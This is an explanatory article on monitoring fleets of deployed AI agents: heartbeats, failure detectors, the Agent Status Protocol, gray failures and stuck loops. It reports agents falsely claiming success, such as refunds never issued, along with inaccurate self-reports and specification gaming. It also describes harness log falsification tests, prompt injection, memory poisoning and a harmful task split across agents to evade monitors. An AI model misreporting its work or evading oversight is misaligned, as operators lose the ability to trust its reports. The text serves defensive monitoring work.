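# Liveness and anomaly signals across fleets of deployed AI agents

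## What operators can observe in a fleet of AI agents

Liveness and anomaly signals are measurements that show whether an organization's AI agents are running and whether they are behaving as usual. Companies now run hundreds or thousands of copies of an agent at once, too many for a person to watch individually. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through tools over many steps. The US standards agency NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes such a system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. This software, which engineers often call the harness, passes instructions to the model, carries out the tool calls the model requests, and feeds back the results.

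An instance is one running copy of an agent. An organization's fleet is all the instances it runs, and the organization is their operator and is responsible for them. Many of the signals operators can observe come from older work on fleets of servers, where the main concern is liveness, meaning whether a machine is running and able to respond. Operators learn much less from the liveness of an agent. Cloud software treats a service as healthy if it returns HTTP 200, the web's standard success code, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that this code is no evidence that an agent did its work correctly.

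### An example fleet and its records

Suppose an airline runs 1,000 instances of a customer-service agent. All use the same model, the same prompt and the same four tools for looking up bookings, changing flights, issuing refunds and sending emails. The instances run on 50 of the airline's own machines, 20 to a machine. The airline rents the model from a provider and reaches it over the internet. At a busy hour, the fleet handles a thousand conversations at once.

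Each instance reports on itself through heartbeats, which are small messages sent at regular intervals to show it is running, and through status reports, for example that it has issued a refund and closed a case. A monitoring page can collect these for the whole fleet. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes one that groups running agents by host and shows when each last reported. Hong notes that a heartbeat is evidence that an agent reported recently, but judging its work requires other records.

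Status reports carry more detail, but much of it is the model's own account. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such accounts with the database in simulated customer-service conversations, using eight model families from around the end of 2025. The agents failed in 393 of the 1,797 airline conversations. In 45% of those failures, or about one airline conversation in ten, the agent ended by reporting a success that the database did not show, such as a refund that was never issued. The share was 47% among retail failures but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani cautions that one such setting cannot prove that the checking made the difference.

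The harness writes the trace, an ordered record of an instance's model calls, tool calls and results. Engineers usually store it as spans, one for each timed step. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared vocabulary for these records, has fields for the agent's identity and version, the model, the conversation, token counts and errors. (Providers measure model use in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words.) The text of the messages is optional. An airline that omits it to protect its customers can see that the model answered in 180 tokens but not what it wrote. Operators reading a trace can also misjudge where a fault began, since an outdated entry in an agent's memory at step 3 may cause no visible failure until step 18.

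The host machine's operating system tracks which processes are running, how much memory they use and how they exit. It can also record an agent's network traffic and system calls from outside the agent. *AgentSight* (2025) does this with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel.

The model provider counts tokens because it bills for them. An instance whose count falls to zero has stopped calling the model, and one whose count jumps tenfold may be repeating itself. The remaining records come from the systems the agent acts on. The airline's payment system records refunds, its mail gateway records outgoing email, and its authorization server, which issues permissions, records every credential an instance requests.

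### Why the writer of a record matters

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues for preferring records that the agent cannot write. An agent that sends two permitted emails in a month and logs both produces the same log as one that also sends a third email without permission and leaves it out. No rule that reads only the log can tell the two cases apart. Signatures and hash chains, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it so that later edits show, protect existing entries but cannot reveal one that the agent never made. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system, explicitly lists completeness among the things the system does not aim for.

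Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Hearsay*. They altered a harness so that it falsified its own record in 28 runs, dropping a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness's hash chain still verified in all 28. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness that logged traffic to and from the model and the processes the harness started. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record exposed all 28 falsifications. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, because it neither processed nor logged replies in a form it did not accept.

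Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Most agents keep a plain log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The airline would therefore have to arrange the second record itself, for instance by sending all model calls through a gateway that the instances cannot alter. The provider may also hold a copy. In the *Hearsay* experiments, the provider's stored versions of 708 model calls matched the ledger byte for byte, so such a copy could be used to check the ledger if someone suspects the operator of editing it.

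Outside records have gaps too. In one test, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log of model traffic, so the log also recorded a pass. Only the exit code of the test process, recorded on the environment side, revealed the change. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, a signed agent log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four, but people share the agent's account, so the gateway's record doesn't show who sent the fourth. The airline can easily avoid this problem by giving each instance its own credentials. The *Hearsay* runs were also limited to coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and nobody has yet shown the same results for a thousand simultaneous customer-service conversations.

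### Kinds of fault and sources of trouble

Engineers classify faults by how they affect the rest of the system. In a crash, the instance stops and sends nothing more. If the network loses an instance's heartbeat, the instance is still working, but from the monitoring server this looks exactly like a crash. A gray failure is a fault that users notice while the system's health checks still pass. In a Byzantine fault, the most general kind, the component may do anything, including send false or contradictory messages. An instance that tells a customer about a refund it never made has a Byzantine fault, even if the cause is a mistake rather than malice.

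Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what amounts to a gray failure. On March 26, 2026, the company changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to make sessions idle for over an hour drop their older reasoning once. A bug made those sessions keep dropping it at every later turn. The agent kept running and answering, but users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code review and automated tests, and at first neither staff use nor company evaluations reproduced the complaints.

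The same kind of fault can have different causes. Some are ordinary, such as a bug, a full disk or an expired certificate. Others involve an outsider who takes over an agent or its host. NIST lists several routes into the agent: instructions hidden in material it reads (indirect prompt injection), poisoned training data, and backdoors deliberately placed in the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a hostile document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behavior weeks later in an unrelated session.

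A model that nobody has tampered with can also cause problems. NIST's example is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Such a model can also make false reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes found.

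The right response depends on the cause. A restart fixes most crashes, but it doesn't help an instance whose poisoned memory survives the restart. If the model is at fault, the other 999 instances run the same model. The table shows which records could reveal which problems in the airline's fleet.

| Record | Writer | Crash or lost message | Gray failure | Takeover by an outsider | Model misbehaving unprompted |
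|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | Instance | Yes, but the two look alike | No | Only if the intruder stops them | No |
| Status reports | Instance | Yes, when they stop | If the model reports the failure | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Traces | Harness | Yes, when they break off | Often, through errors and repeated steps | Often, unless the intruder controls the harness | Often, if they include message text |
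| Process state | Host | Yes, and it separates a crash from a lost message | Sometimes | Unexpected programs or connections, unless the intruder controls the host | Unexpected programs or connections |
| Token use | Model provider | Yes, when calls stop | Sometimes, through unusual volume | Sometimes, through unusual volume | Sometimes, through unusual volume |
| Credential and network use | Other systems | Weakly | Refunds reported but never made | Yes, for actions that pass through these systems | Yes, for actions that pass through these systems |

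No single record covers every column. Chu goes further, with a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system has no power to detect an attack localized at another. The theorem concerns localized attacks, but real attacks often leave evidence in several places. For example, an intruder who makes an instance email out a customer list may leave evidence in the trace, in the host's network records and at the mail gateway. A takeover of the host is worse because the intruder can then forge the heartbeats, traces and process records together. Attestation, signed evidence of what software a machine is running, exists partly for that case.

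### What the provider sees and what the customer sees

The records are also split among organizations, and the split depends on who runs the model. *From Models to Services* (2026) distinguishes several arrangements. With a public interface like the airline's, the provider controls the model and the machines that serve it. In a private deployment, the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. When a customer reaches the model through a reseller, the customer cannot verify which model is answering unless someone adds a way to check.

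A customer in the airline's position can log all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls at its own gateway. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) notes that such a customer has no access to the model's weights or internal activity, no independent view of the machines that run it, and no control over updates. The provider may change the model behind all 1,000 instances at once. But only the airline can check a reported refund against its payment system.

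The provider sees little about each customer but sees a great many customers, the opposite of the operator's view. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed four large services (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) and found that all of them count tokens for each request and tie requests to an authenticated account. How long they keep the contents varies. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but offers a zero-retention option that leaves it much less to review later. If the airline uses one key for its whole fleet of a thousand instances, the provider may see only a single busy account.

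A view across many customers helps most against patterns that no single customer could notice. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigation to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later operations, up to August 2026, in seven areas of harm. These cases show that a provider can search across accounts, but they involve customers or intruders misusing a model, so they are weak evidence that a provider would notice a legitimate customer's fleet going wrong.

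Some activity does not show up in either view. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes one agent splitting a harmful task among several others, so that an operator can see the purpose only by joining their traces. If some of those agents belong to another company, the airline cannot join the traces on its own.

### Detection delay, false alarms and base rates

Three quantities determine whether a signal is useful. The first is detection delay, the time from the start of a fault to the alert that reveals it. Anthropic fixed its memory bug on April 10, fifteen days after shipping it, and needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. If a comparable bug made each of the airline's instances mishandle one refund a day, fifteen days would mean 15,000 wrong refunds. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transfers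 and sent messages as irreversible actions, for which late detection is least useful.

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that trigger an alert. Small tests give only a rough estimate of it. Dai and colleagues checked 84 unaltered records for invented or rewritten entries and got no false alarms, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3.5%, or 35 false alarms per 1,000 unaltered records.

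The base rate is how common the fault is among all the cases checked, whether or not anything detects it. Call it *b*. If a detector catches a share *d* of real faults and has a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of its alerts that are real is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

If a detector catches 95% of faults and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of its alerts that are real depends on how common the fault is. If it is used to find false reports of success, and these occur in one conversation in ten, as in Advani's airline data, about 91% of its alerts would be real. If it is used to find hijacked instances, and there is one in the fleet of 1,000, it would raise about ten false alarms for the one real case, so only 9% of its alerts would be real. Repetition makes this worse, because a check that runs every minute on every instance would produce some 14,400 false alarms a day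 at the same false-alarm rate.

The airline can require stronger evidence before it raises an alert, which reduces false alarms but delays alerts and misses more faults. It can also vary the threshold with the action, so that weaker evidence is enough to hold a large refund for a second check but not to interrupt a conversation about seat numbers.

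## How heartbeats and timeouts detect an agent that has stopped

A monitor has to infer from missing heartbeats that an instance has stopped. Heartbeats can go missing because the instance crashed or a message was lost, but also because the instance is busy with something that takes longer than usual. Computer scientists have studied failure detectors, the programs that judge whether an instance has stopped, for about three decades.

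### Why a slow instance can look like a dead one

Suppose the airline's monitor declares an instance dead after 30 seconds without a heartbeat. This rule never misclassifies a running instance if its heartbeats always arrive less than 30 seconds apart. Without such a limit, a heartbeat may take 31 seconds to arrive. After 30 seconds the monitor has received nothing, just as it would after a crash, so it declares the running instance dead. A longer timeout has the same problem, because a longer delay is also possible. The monitor could rule out this error only by waiting forever, but then it would never detect a crash.

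A system is asynchronous if it has no limit on message delays, clock drift or the time a processing step takes. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Mike Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement among the processes of such a system if even one may crash. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), traced this result to the difficulty of telling a crashed process from a very slow one. They proposed giving each process a failure detector that may make mistakes, and worked out which mistakes a system can tolerate. The detector keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed, and removes a process from the list if a message from it arrives later.

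Chandra and Toueg describe detectors by their completeness, which concerns the crashes they must catch, and their accuracy, which limits their false suspicions. They define the main forms as follows:

- Strong completeness: eventually, every working process permanently suspects every process that has crashed.
- Weak completeness: eventually, at least one working process permanently suspects each process that has crashed.
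- Strong accuracy: no process comes under suspicion before it crashes.
- Weak accuracy: at least one working process never comes under suspicion.

Each form of accuracy also has an "eventual" version, which has to hold only from some point onward. A useful detector needs both completeness and accuracy, since it could be perfectly complete just by suspecting every process, or perfectly accurate by suspecting none. A detector with strong completeness and eventual strong accuracy is called "eventually perfect", written ◇P. It may wrongly suspect any process for a while, but from some point on it suspects all the crashed processes and no others. If most processes keep working, they can reach agreement with a much weaker detector, which needs only weak completeness and, eventually, at least one working process that no process suspects.

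No detector can guarantee even these weaker properties in a fully asynchronous system, because that would contradict the 1985 proof. In practice, the properties only have to hold long enough to finish the task. Chandra and Toueg outline a simple method in which every process regularly announces that it is alive. A monitor that has wrongly suspected a process lengthens its timeout for that process. If delays have a limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop.

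Programs that rely on a detector must tolerate its mistakes. In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms, a malfunctioning detector can stop the processes from reaching a decision but can never make them reach conflicting ones. The airline would need a similar guarantee for refunds, because if its monitor wrongly suspects an instance and gives the case to another, both may pay the customer. Isis, an early toolkit for distributed programs, handled false suspicions by forcing the suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. Leases, which expire unless the instance renews them, can also stop the first instance from acting.

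### Fixed and estimated timeouts

The simplest detector restarts a timer at every heartbeat and raises an alarm when the timer reaches a fixed limit. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) explains that a shorter limit detects crashes sooner but causes more false alarms. If the airline's instances send a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the limit is 12 seconds, any heartbeat that comes 2 seconds late causes a false alarm. A limit of 60 seconds avoids that but may leave a customer waiting for a minute with a dead instance. A fixed limit also cannot adapt, and *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (Dobre, Pop and colleagues, 2009) points out that a timeout that is long in one system can be very short in another.

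Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2002), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, replaced the fixed limit with an estimate of when the next heartbeat should arrive. The instance numbers its heartbeats and sends them at a known interval Δ. If heartbeat *i* arrived at time *A*ᵢ, the monitor estimates the arrival of heartbeat *k* + 1 as

(*k* + 1) × Δ + the average of (*A*ᵢ − *i* × Δ) over recent heartbeats.

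It then adds a constant safety margin and suspects the instance if the heartbeat has not arrived by then. Suppose Δ is 10 seconds and the first four heartbeats arrive at 10.2, 20.4, 30.1 and 40.5 seconds. They are late by 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, or 0.3 on average, so the monitor estimates that the fifth will arrive at 50.3 seconds. With a margin of 2 seconds, it suspects the instance at 52.3 seconds. A simple timer of 12.3 seconds, restarted when the fourth heartbeat arrived at 40.5, would run until 52.8. The difference grows if the last heartbeat before a crash is very late, because the simple timer then starts late.

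Chen and colleagues also introduced the measures that researchers still use to compare detectors. Detection time is the time from a crash to the start of permanent suspicion. The mistake rate is how often the detector starts to suspect a working process, and query accuracy is the probability that its answer is correct at a random moment. Over the same period, a detector that makes one mistake lasting an hour has a lower mistake rate but worse query accuracy than one that makes a hundred mistakes lasting a tenth of a second each. An operator that restarts an instance at every alarm should care most about the mistake rate.

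### Accrual detectors

A timeout gives a yes-or-no answer, but an operator may want to respond in stages. An accrual detector instead reports a suspicion level, a number that rises the longer a heartbeat is overdue. Hayashibara and colleagues, who introduced the idea, give the example of a program that distributes jobs to workers. At a low suspicion level, the program stops sending a worker new jobs. At a moderate level, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high level, it removes the worker from its list. The airline could likewise stop routing new customers to a silent instance well before taking away its open conversations.

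Their detector records the gaps between recent heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of their tests, and estimates how the gaps are distributed. If *t* is the time since the last heartbeat, the suspicion level is

φ(*t*) = −log₁₀ P(the next heartbeat arrives later than *t*).

A φ of 1 means 10% of ordinary gaps between heartbeats last at least as long as the current silence, a φ of 2 means 1% do, and a φ of 3 means 0.1% do. Hayashibara and colleagues assumed the gaps follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. With a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, a silence of 14 seconds is two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.3% of gaps last longer, so φ is 1.6. At 20 seconds, or five standard deviations, the share falls to about 3 in 10 million and φ reaches 6.5.

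The level measures only how unusual the silence is. The probability that the instance has crashed also depends on how often instances crash. If heartbeats arrive 10 seconds apart on average, the airline's 1,000 instances would produce 8.64 million gaps a day. A threshold of 3 would therefore cause about 8,600 false alarms a day, and a threshold of 6.5 would cause two or three.

Agents are harder to monitor because their timing can be much less regular. A model call may take two seconds or several minutes, depending on how much text the model reads and writes and how busy the provider is. If an instance sends a heartbeat only when it finishes a step, the gaps vary just as much. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve, is a plausible fit because it allows a few very long gaps among many short ones. With a median gap of 10 seconds and a standard deviation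 of 1 in the natural logarithm, about 24% of gaps exceed 20 seconds, so φ at 20 seconds is only 0.6, compared with 6.5 for the regular heartbeats. The table gives the silence needed to reach three levels of φ.

| Suspicion level | Share of ordinary gaps that last longer | Silence needed, normal gaps | Silence needed, log-normal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.6 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16.2 seconds | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
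| 6.5 | about 3 in 10 million | 20 seconds | 25 minutes |

A detector that assumes the gaps are normally distributed would do worse than the last column suggests. These log-normal gaps have a mean of 16.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 21.6 seconds. A detector that fits a normal distribution to that mean and standard deviation reports a level of 3 after about 83 seconds. But 1.7% of gaps last that long, so the detector would raise 17 times as many false alarms as its threshold implies.

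Hayashibara and colleagues' experiment had a milder version of this problem. For a week in April 2004, a computer in Switzerland sent one in Japan about ten heartbeats a second, 5.8 million in all. Neither machine failed, so every suspicion was a mistake. The network lost 0.4% of the heartbeats, and a single loss caused suspicion until the threshold reached somewhere between 8 and 12, even though a level of 8 is supposed to mean a gap that occurs once in 100 million heartbeats. At thresholds above 10 or 11, detection time rose sharply. The accrual detector performed about as well as Chen's, slightly better when set to detect failures quickly and slightly worse when set to avoid false suspicions. Its main advantage was therefore that several programs could apply their own thresholds to the same number.

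The method is now common in server software. Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, part of a toolkit for distributed programs, uses the same formula with a normal distribution. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, from the documentation of a distributed data store, gives example settings of one heartbeat a second, a threshold of 10 and a window of 200 samples. It also sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, so that a run of very regular heartbeats doesn't make the detector oversensitive, and a separate limit of 60 seconds without any heartbeat. In the Cassandra database, a level of 5 means that detection takes 10 to 15 seconds in practice, according to the University of Illinois' *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra*.

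For agents, an operator could replace the bell curve with a histogram of past gaps, as some later detectors do. But with only 1,000 recorded gaps, the operator can't reliably estimate how often silences occur if they are rarer than one in 1,000. It is simpler to send heartbeats from a separate part of the program that keeps running during model calls, which makes them regular again. Timeouts can then be short, but the heartbeats no longer show whether the agent's work is advancing, so the operator needs a progress counter to track that.

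### A benchmark on real network traces

Researchers have proposed many refinements of these detectors, usually testing each against only a few rivals. In November 2026, Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini published a common benchmark in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* They reviewed 14 detectors and implemented 13, including Chen's, the φ detector, and designs that send probes or share suspected failures. They ran the tests on four computers in the PlanetLab research network, two in Sweden, one in Poland and one in Belgium. One computer monitored the other three.

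The researchers recorded heartbeats for 24 hours in each setting and replayed the same recordings to ten of the detectors, so that delays and losses were identical for all ten. The other three detectors probe or cooperate, so the researchers ran them live for about two hours per configuration. Computers sent heartbeats or probes either 10 or 100 times a second, under three levels of extra load. The researchers simulated crashes by hiding a computer's messages for 30 seconds at a time. For each setting, they fixed a maximum detection time, from 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds, and picked the detector that met it with the fewest errors.

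No detector was best in every case. With a limit of 500 milliseconds, a variant of Chen's detector called 2W ranked first in 12 of 16 combinations of setting and accuracy measure, and with a limit of 2 seconds it ranked first in 10. 2W keeps a long history of heartbeats and a short one that contains only the latest, so it can react to a sudden delay without losing its record of normal timing. At limits of 200 milliseconds or less, the best detector depended on the setting and often on which kind of error mattered.

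More frequent heartbeats helped only when detection had to be very fast. With a 100-millisecond limit on detection time and no crashes, sending 100 heartbeats a second instead of 10 cut the mistake rate from 7.27 to 0.072 per second. At 500 milliseconds, sending 10 a second gave slightly fewer mistakes, 0.0058 per second against 0.0074. An operator who can wait half a minute to detect a crash therefore has little reason to collect heartbeats many times a second.

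During the recording with the lightest load, one computer fell silent for 219.7 seconds. This caused only one false suspicion, so it barely changed the mistake rate, but the detectors were wrong for over three and a half minutes. That made the lightest load look three to four times worse than the others on query accuracy at the 2-second limit. A day of recordings from three machines is too short to estimate how often such gaps occur.

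The benchmark used no heartbeats from AI agents, and its timescales are far from theirs, so the detectors that did best in it may not do best for agents. The lowest mistake rate at 10 heartbeats a second and a 2-second limit was 0.00021 per second, or about 18 false suspicions a day for each monitored machine. A fleet of 1,000 instances would have about 18,000 a day at that rate. The benchmark's method for selecting a detector is more useful to an agent operator than its rankings. The operator could record its own heartbeats, set the longest detection time it can accept and replay the recordings to each detector. Wang and colleagues have published their code and recordings.

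### Detection between peers, and monitors that are slow

The detectors described so far can run on one central monitor, but that monitor may fail. If every machine instead monitored every other, a fleet of 1,000 would send 999,000 heartbeats per interval. SWIM, a widely used protocol for tracking group membership, divides the work among the members so that the load on each does not increase as the group grows.

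*Lifeguard* (Dadgar, Phillips and Currey, 2017) explains how the SWIM protocol works. In each round, every member picks one other member and sends it a short message called a ping. If no reply arrives in time, the sender asks several other members to ping the same target, in case the problem lies in its own connection to the target. If they get no reply either, the sender marks the target as suspect and spreads this news by attaching it to its next messages. The target can refute the suspicion by announcing that it is alive. If the announcement doesn't arrive before another timeout, the group declares the target dead.

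This works badly when the member doing the checking is slow. An overloaded machine may receive replies but take too long to process them, so it suspects healthy members and then misses their refutations. Dadgar and colleagues at HashiCorp reproduced the problem on 100 virtual machines running Consul, the company's widely used program, which relies on SWIM. They overloaded some machines with calculations for five minutes. With only four machines overloaded, healthy machines reported other healthy machines dead hundreds of times.

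Lifeguard, an extension of SWIM, makes each member adjust its timeout to its own condition. Every member keeps a score from 0 to 8. The score rises by one when a ping fails, when helpers do not respond as expected, or when the member has to refute a suspicion about itself. It falls by one after each successful ping. The member multiplies its timeout by the score plus one, so a normal wait of half a second can grow to 4.5 seconds. A member that gets few replies therefore becomes slower to suspect others of having failed.

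Lifeguard also adjusts how long a member waits before declaring a suspect dead. The wait shrinks as other members independently report the same suspicion. In a group of 128 members with the settings used in the main tests, it starts at about 63 seconds. One independent report cuts it to 37 seconds, a second to 21 and a third to about 10.5. A slow member that misses these reports keeps the full wait, which leaves more time for a refutation to reach it. Lifeguard also prioritizes telling the suspect about the suspicion, so that it can respond sooner.

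Dadgar and colleagues tested the changes with 128 copies of Consul on one virtual machine, repeatedly pausing the messages of up to 32 copies at a time. Across all the runs, SWIM falsely declared healthy members dead 339,002 times, compared with 5,193 times for Lifeguard, a 65-fold reduction. False reports made by healthy members fell from 1,326 to 25. The median time to detect a real failure rose only from 12.44 to 12.45 seconds, but the slowest 0.1% of detections took at least 21.2 seconds, up from 19.4. Members sent 11% more messages but slightly less data. With shorter waits, Lifeguard cut the median detection time by about 45%, and healthy members still made 68% fewer false reports than with SWIM.

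The airline could use this kind of detection among its 50 host machines, with each host checking its own 20 instances locally. Lifeguard corrects for slow monitors, such as a host overloaded by its instances. The same correction would help a central monitor. If heartbeats from most of the fleet seem to stop at once, the monitor should allow for the possibility that it has fallen behind.

### The Agent Status Protocol

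Operators that run agents built with different software also need a common heartbeat format. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues proposed one in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* on October 16, 2026. Most of them belong to the Open Voice Interoperability Initiative, a project of the Linux Foundation's AI and data branch. ASP is at version 0.1, a working draft that no standards body has reviewed, and Gosmar and colleagues report no measurements of how it performs.

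In ASP, agents send short status messages to a server that the operator runs, and the server passes the fleet's current state to dashboards and other programs. An agent can report, for example, that it is busy, that its provider has limited its requests, or that a task is waiting for a person's approval. The messages never contain prompts or model outputs. ASP also defines what it means when an agent sends nothing, which ordinary monitoring records leave unclear. In OpenTelemetry, for instance, a missing span may mean that nothing happened, that the software recorded only a sample, or that the agent died.

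Each agent declares a heartbeat interval between 1 and 300 seconds when it registers. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent unreachable. Any other message from the agent counts as a heartbeat, but messages that other programs send about it do not. In the draft's example, an agent with a 10-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39, and the server marks it unreachable 25 seconds later, at 17:02:04. The server keeps displaying the agent's last known task but labels it out of date. The server clears the unreachable mark as soon as the agent sends another message.

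The factor of 2.5 allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay. With a 10-second interval, a single loss leaves a gap of 20 seconds, but two losses in a row leave a gap of 30 seconds and trigger an alarm. At that interval, 10,000 instances send 86.4 million heartbeats a day. If the network loses 0.1% of them independently, the chance that two consecutive heartbeats are both lost is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the server would raise about 86 false alarms a day. If 20 instances also crashed each day, about a fifth of the alarms would be real.

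Most of these false alarms would last about five seconds, until the next heartbeat arrived, so the operator could avoid acting on them by waiting a little longer. ASP lets operators raise the factor but forbids values below 2. At 3.5, a false alarm requires three heartbeats in a row to be lost, which would happen about once every 12 days. However, detecting a crash would take 25 to 35 seconds, compared with 15 to 25 seconds at 2.5.

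Real losses often come in bursts. *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (Sotoma and Madeira, 2003) extends Chen's analysis, which used only an average loss rate, to cover them. On the link between Switzerland and Japan, the longest burst was 1,093 heartbeats, or about two minutes. Independent losses at the measured rate would probably not have produced even three in a row during the week. Suppose the large fleet still loses 0.1% of its heartbeats overall, but each loss makes the next heartbeat 50% likely to be lost as well. False alarms then rise from 86 to about 21,600 a day, and raising the factor to 3.5 only halves them. ASP sends its heartbeats over web connections that retransmit lost data, which turns many brief losses into delays but does not help during a two-minute outage.

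When an agent misses its deadline, the server can also contact it directly if the agent has provided an address. A reply suggests that the agent's process is running and only its reporting has failed. Whether or not the agent replies, ASP leaves it marked as unreachable and uses the result only to give a more precise reason. Agents behind a firewall often cannot be contacted this way. Agents that exist only for the length of one request cannot send regular heartbeats, so ASP recommends that their hosting platform report for them.

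ASP's timeout depends only on the interval the agent declares, whereas Chen's detector and the accrual detectors adapt to past gaps. An agent that cannot send anything during a model call therefore has to declare an interval as long as its longest ordinary call. At the maximum interval of 300 seconds, the server takes up to 12.5 minutes to notice a crash. If an agent with the log-normal gaps described earlier declared 10 seconds instead, 18% of its ordinary gaps would exceed the 25-second limit. A fleet of 1,000 such agents would cause more than 900,000 false alarms a day.

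The draft recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop rather than from a separate thread, because a thread runs independently and can keep sending heartbeats while the main loop is stuck. Developers who follow this advice and want short intervals between heartbeats have to write the main loop so that it can send them while it waits for the model.

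## Agents that send heartbeats but make no progress

If an agent's main loop is stuck but a separate thread keeps sending heartbeats, the agent has a gray failure, because its health check passes while users wait for answers. Peng Huang and six colleagues described gray failures in a 2017 paper on cloud systems. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) explains that, by their definition, a system has a gray failure when at least one application using it detects that it is unhealthy, but the observer inside the system that checks its health reports it as healthy.

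Huang and colleagues give an example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which runs virtual machines on one group of computers and keeps their virtual disks on another, so every machine reaches its disk over a network. If a storage or network fault cuts a machine off from its disk, the machine crashes. If the original fault goes undetected, the detector on the computing side may wrongly attribute the crash to the virtual machine's software. The researchers had seen teams blame each other for such incidents because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

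They proposed combining observations from different components, so that disagreement between them reveals the fault. The Agent Status Protocol (ASP), the draft heartbeat standard, has an optional rule of this kind. If other agents repeatedly time out when they call an agent that reports itself healthy, they can report this to the server, which shows their reports alongside the agent's own. The review objects that gray failures reflect an incomplete specification, since engineers who had fully defined healthy behavior would have built checks for it. For the airline, "answers within a minute" is easy to define and check, but checking "issues the correct refund" requires comparing the refund with other records.

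### How a stuck agent can look healthy

The simplest case is a blocked main loop. If the airline's booking system never responds to a request that has no timeout, the instance waits forever, but its heartbeat thread still sends a "busy" status every 10 seconds.

An instance can also keep working without making progress. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with identical arguments and returns the same result, so the step adds no information. In its example, an agent had one tool to find unvisited servers on a grid and another to mark them as visited. The agent searched three times without marking the server it had found, and got the same coordinates each time.

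In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 which of four exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms, a question it normally answered in five to seven calls. When they replaced its full history with a short working memory, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions "verifying" it.

Agent frameworks let developers limit the number of turns, but developers may omit the limit or place it outside the code that repeats. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 code repositories for paths that could repeat model or tool calls without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such defects in 47 projects. One loop ended only when the model stopped requesting web searches. The scan covered only source code, so it doesn't show how often these agents loop in use.

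Fluent but wrong output is harder to notice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents incidents in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one incident, a malformed character caused an error, and a logging bug put the error messages where the next step expected research notes. The model turned the messages into an analysis of an invented "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

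In another incident, the agent saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename the system reserved for its own use. Any text in that file switched on a mode in which the model replied with only an acknowledgment if nothing needed attention. Another component removed these acknowledgments from outgoing messages. The user got no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

### Progress counters, stall limits and probes

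Sending heartbeats from the main work loop, as ASP recommends, solves only part of this problem. A loop that can send heartbeats while waiting for a model can also send them while waiting for a reply that will never come. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend that each heartbeat include a progress counter, which the agent increments whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, tool call or message.

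The agent can also declare a stall limit when it registers. The server then marks it as stalled if the counter has not risen for that long while at least one of its tasks is working or retrying. The next heartbeat with a higher count clears the mark. A task does not count toward a stall while it is waiting for:

- input from a user or another agent
- a person's approval
- the result of work delegated to another agent
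- its turn in a queue

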